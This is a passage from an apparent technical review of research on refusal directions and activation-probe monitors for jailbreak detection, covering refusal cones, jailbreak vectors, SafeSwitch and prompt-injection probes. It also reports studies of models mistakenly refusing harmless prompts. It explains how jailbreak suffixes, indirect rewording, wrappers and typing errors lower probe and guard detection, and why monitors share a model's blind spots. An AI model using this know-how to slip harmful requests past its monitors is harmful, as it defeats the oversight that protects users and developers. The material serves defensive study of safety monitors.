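To find these directions, the researchers started from random vectors and improved them by gradient descent, keeping the model fixed. The training loss rewarded the model for answering harmful requests with the vector removed and for refusing harmless ones with it added. It also penalised any change in the model's answers to harmless requests when the vector was removed. For a cone, they applied the loss to the basis vectors and to random directions between them.

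They tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Removing a single optimised vector was about as effective as removing the difference in means, with attack success rates of 80.3% and 79.7% respectively on Llama-3 8B. Removing the optimised vector usually did less damage to other abilities. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, Qwen2.5 14B scored 70.8% unmodified, 67.9% without the optimised vector and 63.3% without the difference in means.

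The researchers then drew 256 directions from each cone and measured how well removing each one jailbroke the model. They report cones of up to five dimensions, a tiny part of the activation space, across the models they tested. The least effective directions worked less well as dimensions were added, and in Gemma 2 2B the drop was sharp at five. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one).

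### Whether the directions are independent

A cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, since the toy model has a two-dimensional cone but only one rule. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other, because later layers recombine what earlier layers computed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means made activations in later layers less similar to the difference in means. Removing the difference in means likewise made them less similar to the perpendicular direction.

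Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. Two directions λ and μ are "representationally independent" if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer considered:

```
cos(x, λ) = cos(x after removing μ, λ)
cos(x, μ) = cos(x after removing λ, μ)
```

Adding a penalty for violating these equations produced several nearly independent directions whose removal jailbroke models more often than removing random vectors did. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. Removing several together worked better than removing one, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain.

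This is good evidence against the claim that only one direction controls refusal. The number of directions is less certain, because results varied so much between training runs that the researchers kept the best of several candidates, and because they trained every direction towards the same target answers.

They didn't test any of the directions as a detector. They used a search program to write suffixes that would both jailbreak the model and suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes lowered the activations' similarity to that direction and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing it directly. This shows that an attacker can suppress the direction through text alone. Because suppressing it was an explicit goal of the search, the result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks suppress it.

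### Probes for 55 kinds of harm

Another way to count directions is to train a separate linear probe for each kind of harm. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) did this in *Death by a Thousand Directions* for 55 categories, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They trained each probe on ten prompts from its category and ten from Alpaca, using the output of the attention component in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

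The researchers then counted the perpendicular components needed to account for 95% of the variation among the 55 weight vectors. One was enough in every layer except the second to last, so the probes had nearly the same direction.

Shah and colleagues also found usable information outside that direction. When they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder, accuracy was still high. The new probes also lay mostly along one line, with a single component accounting for at least 84% of the variation in every layer.

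Some of the similarity may arise because every probe used Alpaca as its harmless class. A detector combining the probes averaged only 65% accuracy on HarmBench and a set of school mathematics problems.

Refusal doesn't seem to depend on the direction that these probes share. The model responded safely to 89% of 100 harmful requests before that direction was removed and 91% after. Removing all 55 directions also gave 91%.

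### The case for a nonlinear account

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is inherently nonlinear. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless prompts in six small models and compressed them with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the straight directions along which the data vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP can bend the space to keep neighbouring points together.

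They scored the separation between the two groups with the generalised discrimination value (GDV), where D is the number of dimensions:

```
GDV = (mean distance within groups − mean distance between groups) / √D
```

Each dimension is first rescaled to have the same spread. A GDV of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 means very strong separation. The best layer for each method gave these scores:

| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
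|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.51 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.44 | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Bloom 3B | −0.40 | −0.63 | −0.66 |

The nonlinear methods separated the groups better in all six models, but a straight boundary could still separate them. Suppose two groups are spread evenly along two parallel lines of equal length in a plane. A third line between them separates the groups perfectly, yet their GDV is only −0.44, about the same as the PCA scores, because points at opposite ends of one line are far apart. PCA also keeps the directions along which the data varies most, so it can discard a direction that separates the groups well. A fairer test would compare linear and curved classifiers on the original activations.

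Hildebrandt and colleagues also saw harmful prompts split into smaller clusters in a middle layer of Qwen2 1.5B. This split is more relevant to detection, since a single average may describe several clusters badly. But the clusters might reflect the prompts' topics rather than refusal.

A classifier can tell groups of prompts apart by features that don't explain refusal. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), a simple classifier distinguished three forms of prompt even at layer 1, but a difference-in-means direction predicted refusal with an AUROC above 0.95 only from layer 31. Its AUROC reached 0.996–0.998 in layers 50–55, so a single direction was enough there to predict refusal almost perfectly, though not necessarily to detect jailbreaks.

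### How training changes the number of dimensions

The number of dimensions may depend partly on how developers word the refusals in the training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2 1B, an open model. He subtracted the harmless mean from each harmful prompt's activation and measured the spread of the results with the stable rank:

```
stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²
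```

The values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the size of the data along perpendicular axes, from largest to smallest. The differences (4, 1) and (4, −1) lie mostly along one axis and have a stable rank of 34/32, or about 1.06. The differences (4, 0) and (0, 4) are spread evenly over two axes and have a stable rank of 32/16, or 2. In OLMo-2, the stable rank was around 1 to 3 for sets of 60 prompts.

Labunets attributes these low values to repeated openings such as "I'm sorry". Training on a refusal pushes the last layer's activation towards the vector for the refusal's first token, so if every refusal begins with the same token, training pushes the activations in the same direction. The stable rank of the matrix of target tokens is exactly 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 when all refusals begin with the same token and 4 when they are split equally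 among four. The stable rank of the activations differs from this value because the model's own predictions and its earlier layers also affect it.

Labunets tested the idea by training copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens. He compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the time. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing the difference in means eliminated fewer refusals.

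Labunets tested one small model and didn't try removing several directions at once or measure jailbreak detection. Still, the experiment suggests that the number of refusal directions found in one model may not apply to a model trained on differently worded refusals.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that after Llama-2 7B was trained with noise added to its hidden layers, its activations for harmful and harmless prompts appeared less separable in PCA plots. If trained probes also separate them less well, this training, which is meant to make refusals more robust, could make jailbreaks harder to detect.

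### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

If all jailbreaks changed activations in the same way, a detector trained on a few could catch the rest. Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether they do.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which gave 10,800 attempts including the unmodified requests. They trained probes on the final prompt token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. For each of the ten most successful attacks, they then trained probes without that attack and tested them on it. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes and small neural networks.

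| Model | Linear, familiar attacks | Linear, held-out attack | Network, familiar attacks | Network, held-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77 | 47 | 75 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 62 | 86 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83 | 64 | 81 | 55 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 79 | 87 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 | 41 | 81 | 51 |

The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. But some of the drop could instead occur because a new attack raises or lowers all the scores together, leaving the threshold in the wrong place.

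Kirch and colleagues also conclude that the features are nonlinear, mainly because neural-network probes worked better than linear ones for changing the model's behaviour. Interventions based on the networks raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%, while those based on linear probes raised it to 28%. But the linear method added a fixed vector, whereas the network method adjusted each activation repeatedly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the probe's shape from that of the intervention method. The order also reversed with probes from a single middle layer, where linear probes raised compliance to 33% and networks to only 22%, although these tests did not limit damage to the model's other abilities.

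*Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports that different types of jailbreak change a model's activations in ways that share a component. For each type, the paper computes a "jailbreak vector" by averaging the difference between a request's activations with and without the jailbreak. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.49 to 0.66.

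They then subtracted each vector from the activations on attacks that had previously succeeded, including attacks of other types. On average, fewer than 5% of these attacks still succeeded in each of the four models, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. Part of what the jailbreak vectors have in common is a reduction along the harmfulness direction. When they removed this direction from the vectors, 30–48% of attacks still succeeded in three of the models, but in the fourth, MPT 7B, the figure rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%.

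### How far the designs explain the disagreement

The toy model can produce both results. Attack A changes (3, 3) to (0, 3), so its jailbreak vector is (−3, 0). Subtracting that vector from an attack B prompt changes (3, 0) to (6, 0), and the model refuses. The intervention therefore transfers even though the two attacks changed different entries. But a detector trained to distinguish attack A from harmless requests would rely on the second entry, which is 0 for attack B, so it would miss attack B.

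The transfer of an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the attacks share a mechanism, since any strong enough push towards refusal will stop an attack. The cosine similarities are better evidence, because the real jailbreak vectors clearly overlap, whereas the two in the toy model have a similarity of 0.

The studies also measured different things. A jailbreak vector is the average change in activations when jailbreak text is added to a request. Kirch and colleagues' probes had to separate successful attempts from failed ones, so a change common to both would not have helped. The probes also used activations from the final prompt token, while the jailbreak vectors came from the last token of the instruction.

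Differences in the attacks probably explain less. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* left out the base64 and rot13 encodings that Kirch and colleagues included, but Kirch and colleagues used only the most successful attacks in their held-out tests, and the two collections overlap heavily. The choice of models can't explain everything either, because both studies included Llama 3.2 3B. In that model, jailbreak vectors cut the success rate to 14% on a set of just 50 attacks, while linear probes averaged only 64% accuracy on held-out attacks.

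The two findings are compatible because jailbreaks can share a component that helps restore refusals but is not enough to predict which new attacks will work. Neither study measured how well a detector separates unfamiliar jailbreaks from harmless prompts in the same format.

### What a detector gains from extra directions or a curved boundary

Extra directions can help when attacks affect the activations in different ways, as in the toy model. They may also help with harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it took substantially more components to account for 80% of the variation in activations for these mistaken refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. A single direction fitted to harmful requests may therefore describe mistaken refusals poorly.

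Each extra direction also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a system ran 55 independent probes, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and flagged a prompt whenever any of them fired, it would flag about 42% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.99⁵⁵). Probes with nearly parallel directions, like those of Shah and colleagues, would give false alarms on many of the same prompts, so the combined rate would be lower, but they would also add less new information.

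A curved boundary can exclude harmless prompts that lie between two kinds of attack, but only if the training data include such prompts. It does not make up for attack families missing from the data. AlignTree's curved SVMs did better than its linear ones on some models and worse on others. In Kirch and colleagues' tests on held-out attacks, the nonlinear networks were no more accurate on average than the linear probes (57% versus 59%).

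A developer can check whether a detector has overfit to familiar attacks by holding out whole attack families when choosing the number of directions and the shape of the boundary. The test should include harmless prompts in the same format as the held-out attacks, and the threshold should be fixed beforehand. If a more flexible detector improves only on familiar attacks, the linear one is the safer choice because it has fewer ways to fit their quirks.

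## Whether a probe detects harmful intent or its wording

A probe may fail on unfamiliar attacks because it has learned the wording of its training prompts rather than the intent behind them. Researchers can separate the two by changing one and holding the other fixed.

### Probes on unfamiliar prompt collections

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained SVMs on the last token's final-layer activation in seven open models. Each SVM learned to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one of harmless prompts, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

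The researchers then tested SVMs on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly for three of the models. For Dolly, which contains harmless instructions, this is the percentage the SVM classified as harmless. For HarmBench and AdvBench, it is the percentage detected as harmful.

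| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar prompts | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
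| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

In the worst case (Gemma-3 27B with ForbiddenQuestions), accuracy fell from 99.4% on familiar prompts to 0.0% on HarmBench. The best SVM for any of the seven models detected only 43.4% of AdvBench prompts.

A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because the SVM that detected none of HarmBench's harmful prompts still flagged 10.2% of Dolly's harmless ones. It may have learned to separate questions from commands. The ForbiddenQuestions prompts are questions, while most prompts in Alpaca and AdvBench are commands, so an SVM that treated commands as harmless would miss nearly all of AdvBench. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

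Changing the layer made little difference. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, SVMs on the first, middle and last layers of three models detected 23–46% of AdvBench prompts. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave about the same results as their instruction-tuned versions.

### Classifiers that only count words

If a probe detects intent, it should do much better than a classifier that uses only the prompt's words. Wang and colleagues compared their SVMs with Naive Bayes classifiers, which classify a prompt by how often its words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless prompts. On familiar collections, the Naive Bayes classifiers classified 84–100% of prompts correctly, and usually more than 95%.

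This shows that a classifier can tell the collections apart without a language model. It doesn't show that the SVMs relied on word counts, because a probe that detected intent would also have scored close to 100%. The collections are too easy to separate for accuracy to show which explanation is right. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found the same problem in many public safety datasets. On some of them, a probe was close to its maximum AUROC after training on only 32 labelled prompts.

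### Harmless prompts with a harmful sentence pattern

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts to change the sentence pattern but keep the meaning.

The correct label for a cleaned prompt is "harmless", so accuracy on cleaned prompts is the share that the SVM classifies as harmless. Low accuracy here means many false alarms, whereas on the original prompts it would have meant missed attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for SVMs trained to separate the named harmful collection from Alpaca.

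| Harmful collection | Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Gemma-3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| HarmBench | Gemma-3 4B | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

In Llama-3.1 8B, the SVM flagged 79.4% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts, although they no longer contained harmful requests. After paraphrasing, it flagged only 4%. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on cleaned prompts in Gemma-3 4B, with accuracies of about 23–30%.

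The false alarms on cleaned prompts are strong evidence that these SVMs relied on sentence patterns. The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence, because the researchers paraphrased only harmless prompts. An SVM that labeled everything GPT-4o had reworded as harmless would get the same high scores. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would have shown whether the SVMs could still detect harm when it was worded differently.

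Individual words also caused false alarms. The SVMs had false-positive rates of 40–80% on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain words such as "kill" in harmless contexts.

When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, the models did much better than the SVMs. They correctly classified 96.5–99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts, so they could recognise harmful requests that the SVMs missed. However, the paper reports no such test on the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so the models' answers might also depend on wording.

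### How much of the failure comes from the training data

The SVMs were trained on only one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. If a sentence pattern was common in the harmful prompts and rare in the harmless ones, an SVM could use it to classify prompts with little penalty during training.

Probes trained on other data can do much better on the same tests. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) reports that probes trained on data from a safety system called SafeSwitch detected at least 99.2% of AdvBench and 96.2% of HarmBench, though they also flagged 23–36% of XSTest's safe prompts. The near-zero detection rates in *False Sense of Security* therefore don't apply to probes in general. The false alarms on XSTest are harder to attribute to one narrow dataset.

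Training on more datasets doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Fomin trained probes on many datasets at once, but they detected only 43% of HarmBench prompts when that dataset was held out. Eleven of the 17 datasets in that test were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could often get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activation 89% of the time.

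Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that indicate harm, so a developer can't delete the first kind without losing some of the second. Six other standard methods for reducing dependence on the data source also failed to close the gap.

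Models can classify harmful prompts when asked, so David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended an instruction to classify the user's message as malicious or benign and probed the activation at the end of that instruction. A deployed system could then discard the instruction and continue from the original prompt, so the answer the user receives would not change. The table compares probes with and without the instruction on collections left out of their training.

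| Model | Test collection | AUROC, without → with | Detection rate at 1% false positives, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | AdvBench | 0.983 → 0.996 | 77.7% → 94.4% |
| | HarmBench | 0.809 → 0.911 | 24.2% → 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | AdvBench | 0.987 → 0.992 | 60.8% → 77.3% |
| | HarmBench | 0.891 → 0.927 | 31.0% → 47.2% |
| Gemma-4 12B | AdvBench | 0.980 → 0.993 | 21.0% → 83.7% |
| | HarmBench | 0.851 → 0.921 | 16.8% → 62.0% |

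Even without the instruction, every AUROC was well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the probes had learned something from the broader training data that carried over to new collections. But at a 1% false-positive rate, they missed most of HarmBench. Adding the instruction improved the results in all six cases, but the probes still missed 38–55% of HarmBench.

David and Fomin also tried an instruction with the meaningless labels A and B. In Llama and Gemma, it improved the average AUROC about as much as the labels "malicious" and "benign" did, so that improvement didn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the real labels worked better. They don't claim that the probe measures actual harmfulness.

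Wu and Wei offer better evidence that activations contain information about harm beyond a prompt's style. They built "minimal pairs", in which a harmful and a harmless request share almost all their words. In one pair, both requests ask about printing banknotes at home, but the harmless one refers to stage money. To keep single words from revealing the label, they tracked words that appeared mainly in harmful or mainly in harmless requests and used them in the opposite kind of request in later pairs. They also put both requests in a pair inside the same jailbreak wrapper.

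They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With up to a million labelled examples, the error fell as models grew, roughly following a power law, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

```
error = A × N^(−α)
```

The pattern held for six tasks, including plain harmful requests and requests in jailbreak wrappers. On a true-or-false task, the probe's error fell from 0.18 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion. The probe needed about 8,200 labels on the smaller model to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, compared with 240 on the larger one. A few hundred prompts can therefore be far too few when the two classes have matching words, even though they are more than enough to separate AdvBench from Alpaca.

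These results show that probes can learn from small differences in content. But Wu and Wei built the training and test prompts in the same way, so the results don't establish whether such a probe would detect the same intent in very different wording.

### The same request in indirect and blunt wording

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) changed the wording of harmful requests while keeping their intent. The test used 647 requests from three public collections, with an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each request. The indirect version implies the aim, and the blunt version states it. Two language models checked that the versions had the same intent, and two people checked a sample.

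Gemma-4 31B answered 340 of the requests in indirect wording, 71 in direct wording and 12 in blunt wording. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts.

The indirect requests may have been mild enough that answering them was reasonable. To test this, Karne had two automatic graders judge the answers against the original requests. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

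Karne then tested monitors with thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The linear probe used the last token of the request, and the attention probe learned how much weight to give each token. Latent Guard compares an activation with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows detection rates on the indirect versions, separately for requests the model refused and those it answered. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests the monitor missed and the model answered.

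| Monitor | Reads | Refused requests | Answered requests | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% | 153 |

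Every monitor did better on requests that the model would have refused anyway. The linear probe detected 43% of the indirect requests overall, but only 21% of those the model would otherwise have answered. Its AUROC of 0.91 did not reflect this gap. The three monitors that read activations also missed more of the 344 requests than any text guard except Llama Guard 3.

### Why a probe shares the model's blind spot

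Monitoring the harm signal is meant to catch attacks that suppress refusal but leave that signal intact. However, softer wording lowers the harm signal too. Karne measured the signal along a harmfulness direction at the last token of each request, in units of the standard deviation among harmless prompts. Across the three wordings, requests the model refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9 units, while those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5, below Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1.

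Suppose a model refuses whenever this reading is above 2, and a monitor flags a prompt whenever the same reading is above 2.1. A blunt request with a reading of 4 is both refused and flagged. If softer wording lowers the reading to 1.5, the model answers and the monitor doesn't flag it. This monitor would never prevent a harmful answer, because the model already refuses every prompt it flags. In practice, refusals and flags are less closely linked, so Latent Guard still caught 24% of the indirect requests that the model answered.

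The linear probe learned its own direction from separate training data, so it could have found a feature that doesn't change with the wording. Its low detection rate on answered requests suggests that it didn't. Even with the threshold lowered to allow 10% false positives, the harmfulness direction still missed half of the answered indirect requests, but only 14% of the refused ones.

If a jailbreak only adds text after a harmful request, a probe can still find a strong harm signal at the request's tokens. Rewording the request changes those tokens, so the probe has no unaffected part of the prompt to read.

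Explicit wording has a similar effect on text guards, which don't use the target model's activations. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations between indirect and blunt versions of requests. Adding this change to Qwen3Guard's activations for indirect requests that the target model had answered raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text stayed the same. Using the average change computed from harmless prompts instead raised the share to 96%, while a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. Qwen3Guard therefore appears to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne did not repeat this intervention in the target model, so the evidence there is only correlational.

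Combining monitors didn't remove the blind spot. Karne tested pairs of monitors, flagging a prompt if either monitor did. With the combined false-positive rate limited to 1%, no pair did better than the best single monitor. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than if their errors were independent.

### Typing errors

Changes much smaller than a rewrite can also affect a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained and tested a linear probe on the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1 8B, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. They added about three errors to each test prompt, such as a wrong letter from a neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a full stop in place of a question mark.

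At a 1% false-positive rate, these errors cut the detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC barely changed, falling from 0.9980 to 0.9925. Malicious prompts' scores tended to drop below the threshold, so attacks could get through even when a person could easily read them.

The effect depends on where the error is. A wrong letter rotated the activation at its own token by 43–56 degrees on average, but within about ten tokens the rotation shrank to less than 15% of its original size. Several of the errors in the test were at the end of the message, close to the token the probe used, so the test was harsher than one with the same number of errors placed at random. David and colleagues don't present it as a sample of normal typing.

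The researchers largely solved this problem by appending a short fixed text to the prompt and reading the probe at that text's last token. Errors in the prompt then reduced detection by 0.6 percentage points instead of 12.0. Training the original probe on prompts with errors was less effective, leaving a loss of 3.7 points. The fixed text moves the reading away from local disturbances, but it can't restore a harm signal that a complete rewrite of the prompt has weakened.

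### Training on matched examples

To keep a classifier from relying on a style, a developer can include that style in both the harmful and the harmless training examples. Karne tried this by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and testing it on the other 197. The table compares versions trained on different data, each with its threshold again set to allow 1% false positives on WildChat. The second column covers indirect requests that Gemma-4 31B answered, and the last gives the average detection rate on 24 harmful benchmarks that weren't in training.

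| Training data | Answered requests detected | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
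| The same, plus harmless requests with harm-related words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When only the harmful training examples came in all three wordings, the guard detected nearly every harmful request that the model answered, but it also learned to treat indirect wording as harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of those false alarms. The final version also trained on harmless requests containing words such as "kill", again in three wordings. Its training also penalized changes to the guard's scores on harmless text, so the extra examples may not account for all of the improvement on XSTest.

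Adding harmless training examples can lower a guard's detection rate if they don't match the harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 safe prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke mistaken refusals, to the version with three wordings on both sides. The average detection rate on the other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, and the rate on persuasion attacks fell from 36% to 3.5%. Many OR-Bench prompts use indirect language about sensitive subjects, as persuasion attacks do, so the guard learned to treat that language as safe.

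Karne applied this training only to text guards. Evidence that matched examples also help activation probes comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that an AI agent reads. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied six open models in simulated applications such as banking and email.

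In the usual tests, the harmless examples came from other points in attacked conversations. A classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths had an AUROC of 0.91–0.98. To remove these shortcuts, Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table shows the median share of each that a linear probe flagged on tasks that weren't in the training data but came from the same applications.

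| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| Standard plus clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Standard plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Standard plus both | 16% | 9% |

Each addition mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. The full training set also included attacks written as plain text, so that formatting alone wouldn't indicate an attack. Across the six models, training on the full set reduced false alarms from 41–80% to 4–27% on clean twins and from 92–98% to 3–16% on look-alikes. The classifier stayed the same, so the improvement came from the data.

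The probe did worse in applications it had not seen. False alarms stayed low, with medians of 6% on clean twins and 10% on look-alikes. But at the default threshold, the probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, while the same classifier trained on standard data flagged 89%. Even in familiar applications, the probe flagged 49% of harmless notices that used attack formats for which it had seen no harmless examples. A developer would therefore need matched harmless examples for every attack format in the training data.

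## Which token positions and layers carry the signal

Even a probe trained on well-matched examples can miss an attack if the token it reads no longer carries the signal. Most detectors read only the final prompt token, but some read more, such as AlignTree, which reads eight positions.

### Why detectors read the final token

Attention lets the final prompt token draw on the entire prompt, and the model computes the first word of its answer there. Reading the activation there also gives one vector per prompt, whatever the prompt's length, which suits a simple classifier. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual justification that this activation captures the prompt's overall meaning because the model uses it to predict what comes next.

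However, the final token's activation may not keep all the information in the prompt, even though the token can attend to all of it. If a wrapper tells the model to reply as a pirate, the final activation may mostly reflect how a pirate would start a sentence. A final-token detector assumes that evidence of harm reaches the last token in the same form as it did on the training prompts. One reason to doubt this is the finding that harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different tokens.

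### SafeSwitch

SafeSwitch, a safety system from Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, depends on this assumption. It has two small neural networks, each with a hidden layer of 64 units. One estimates the probability that an instruction is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply:

```
p(harmful answer) = p(harmful instruction) × p(compliance)
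```

When the product of the two probabilities exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch turns on a "refusal head", a set of extra weights in the output layer that makes the model refuse and explain why. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.27 and SafeSwitch does nothing, because the model will probably refuse anyway.

Han and colleagues trained the probes on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 45 categories. For each request, GPT-4 wrote a safe one with the same sentence structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probes worked best in the last few layers, with an F1 score above 85%. Letting the model write three tokens of its answer before probing improved the compliance probe but made the harm probe much worse. The team therefore used the harm probe before the answer began and the compliance probe three tokens into it, which raised the F1 score above 90%.

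SafeSwitch cut the share of SORRY-Bench requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 58% to 7%. The share of safe but suspicious-looking instructions the model answered also fell, from 73.5% to 62.5%. One harmful prompt that the probes missed asked for an explanation of quantum computers, code to reverse a linked list, and a cruel remark about someone's parenting.

### The same requests with and without a wrapper

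Doda tested whether SafeSwitch's harm probe still works when a request is inside a jailbreak. The test used the released probe for Llama-3.1-8B and new equivalents for two other models, all trained only on plain prompts. Doda put SORRY-Bench requests from outside the training data into HarmBench jailbreak templates, producing 900 wrapped prompts. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that the probes flagged.

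| Kind of prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| XSTest safe prompts | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

The underlying requests were the same, so the wrapper caused the drop. Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flagged about a quarter to a third of XSTest's safe prompts. In SafeSwitch, the compliance probe can't compensate when the harm probe misses a request, because a harm probability below 0.5 keeps the product of the two probabilities below 0.5, however likely the model is to comply.

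### Why a wider probe doesn't help

The probe's hidden layer computes 64 weighted sums of the activation's entries. Any part of the activation at right angles to all 64 weight vectors has no effect on the score, so a wider hidden layer might pick up evidence that the narrow one misses. When Doda increased the width from 64 to 1,024, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% in Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

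To find out what the original probes could read, Doda measured the "probe-visible energy" of several directions. For a direction d, this is the share of its squared length that lies in the space spanned by the probe's weight vectors, where Π is the projection onto that space:

```
E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²
```

For example, if activations had three entries and a probe used only the first two, the direction (1, 2, 2) would have an energy of (1 + 4)/(1 + 4 + 4), or 56%. The table gives the percentage energy of three difference-in-means directions at the final token.

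| Direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
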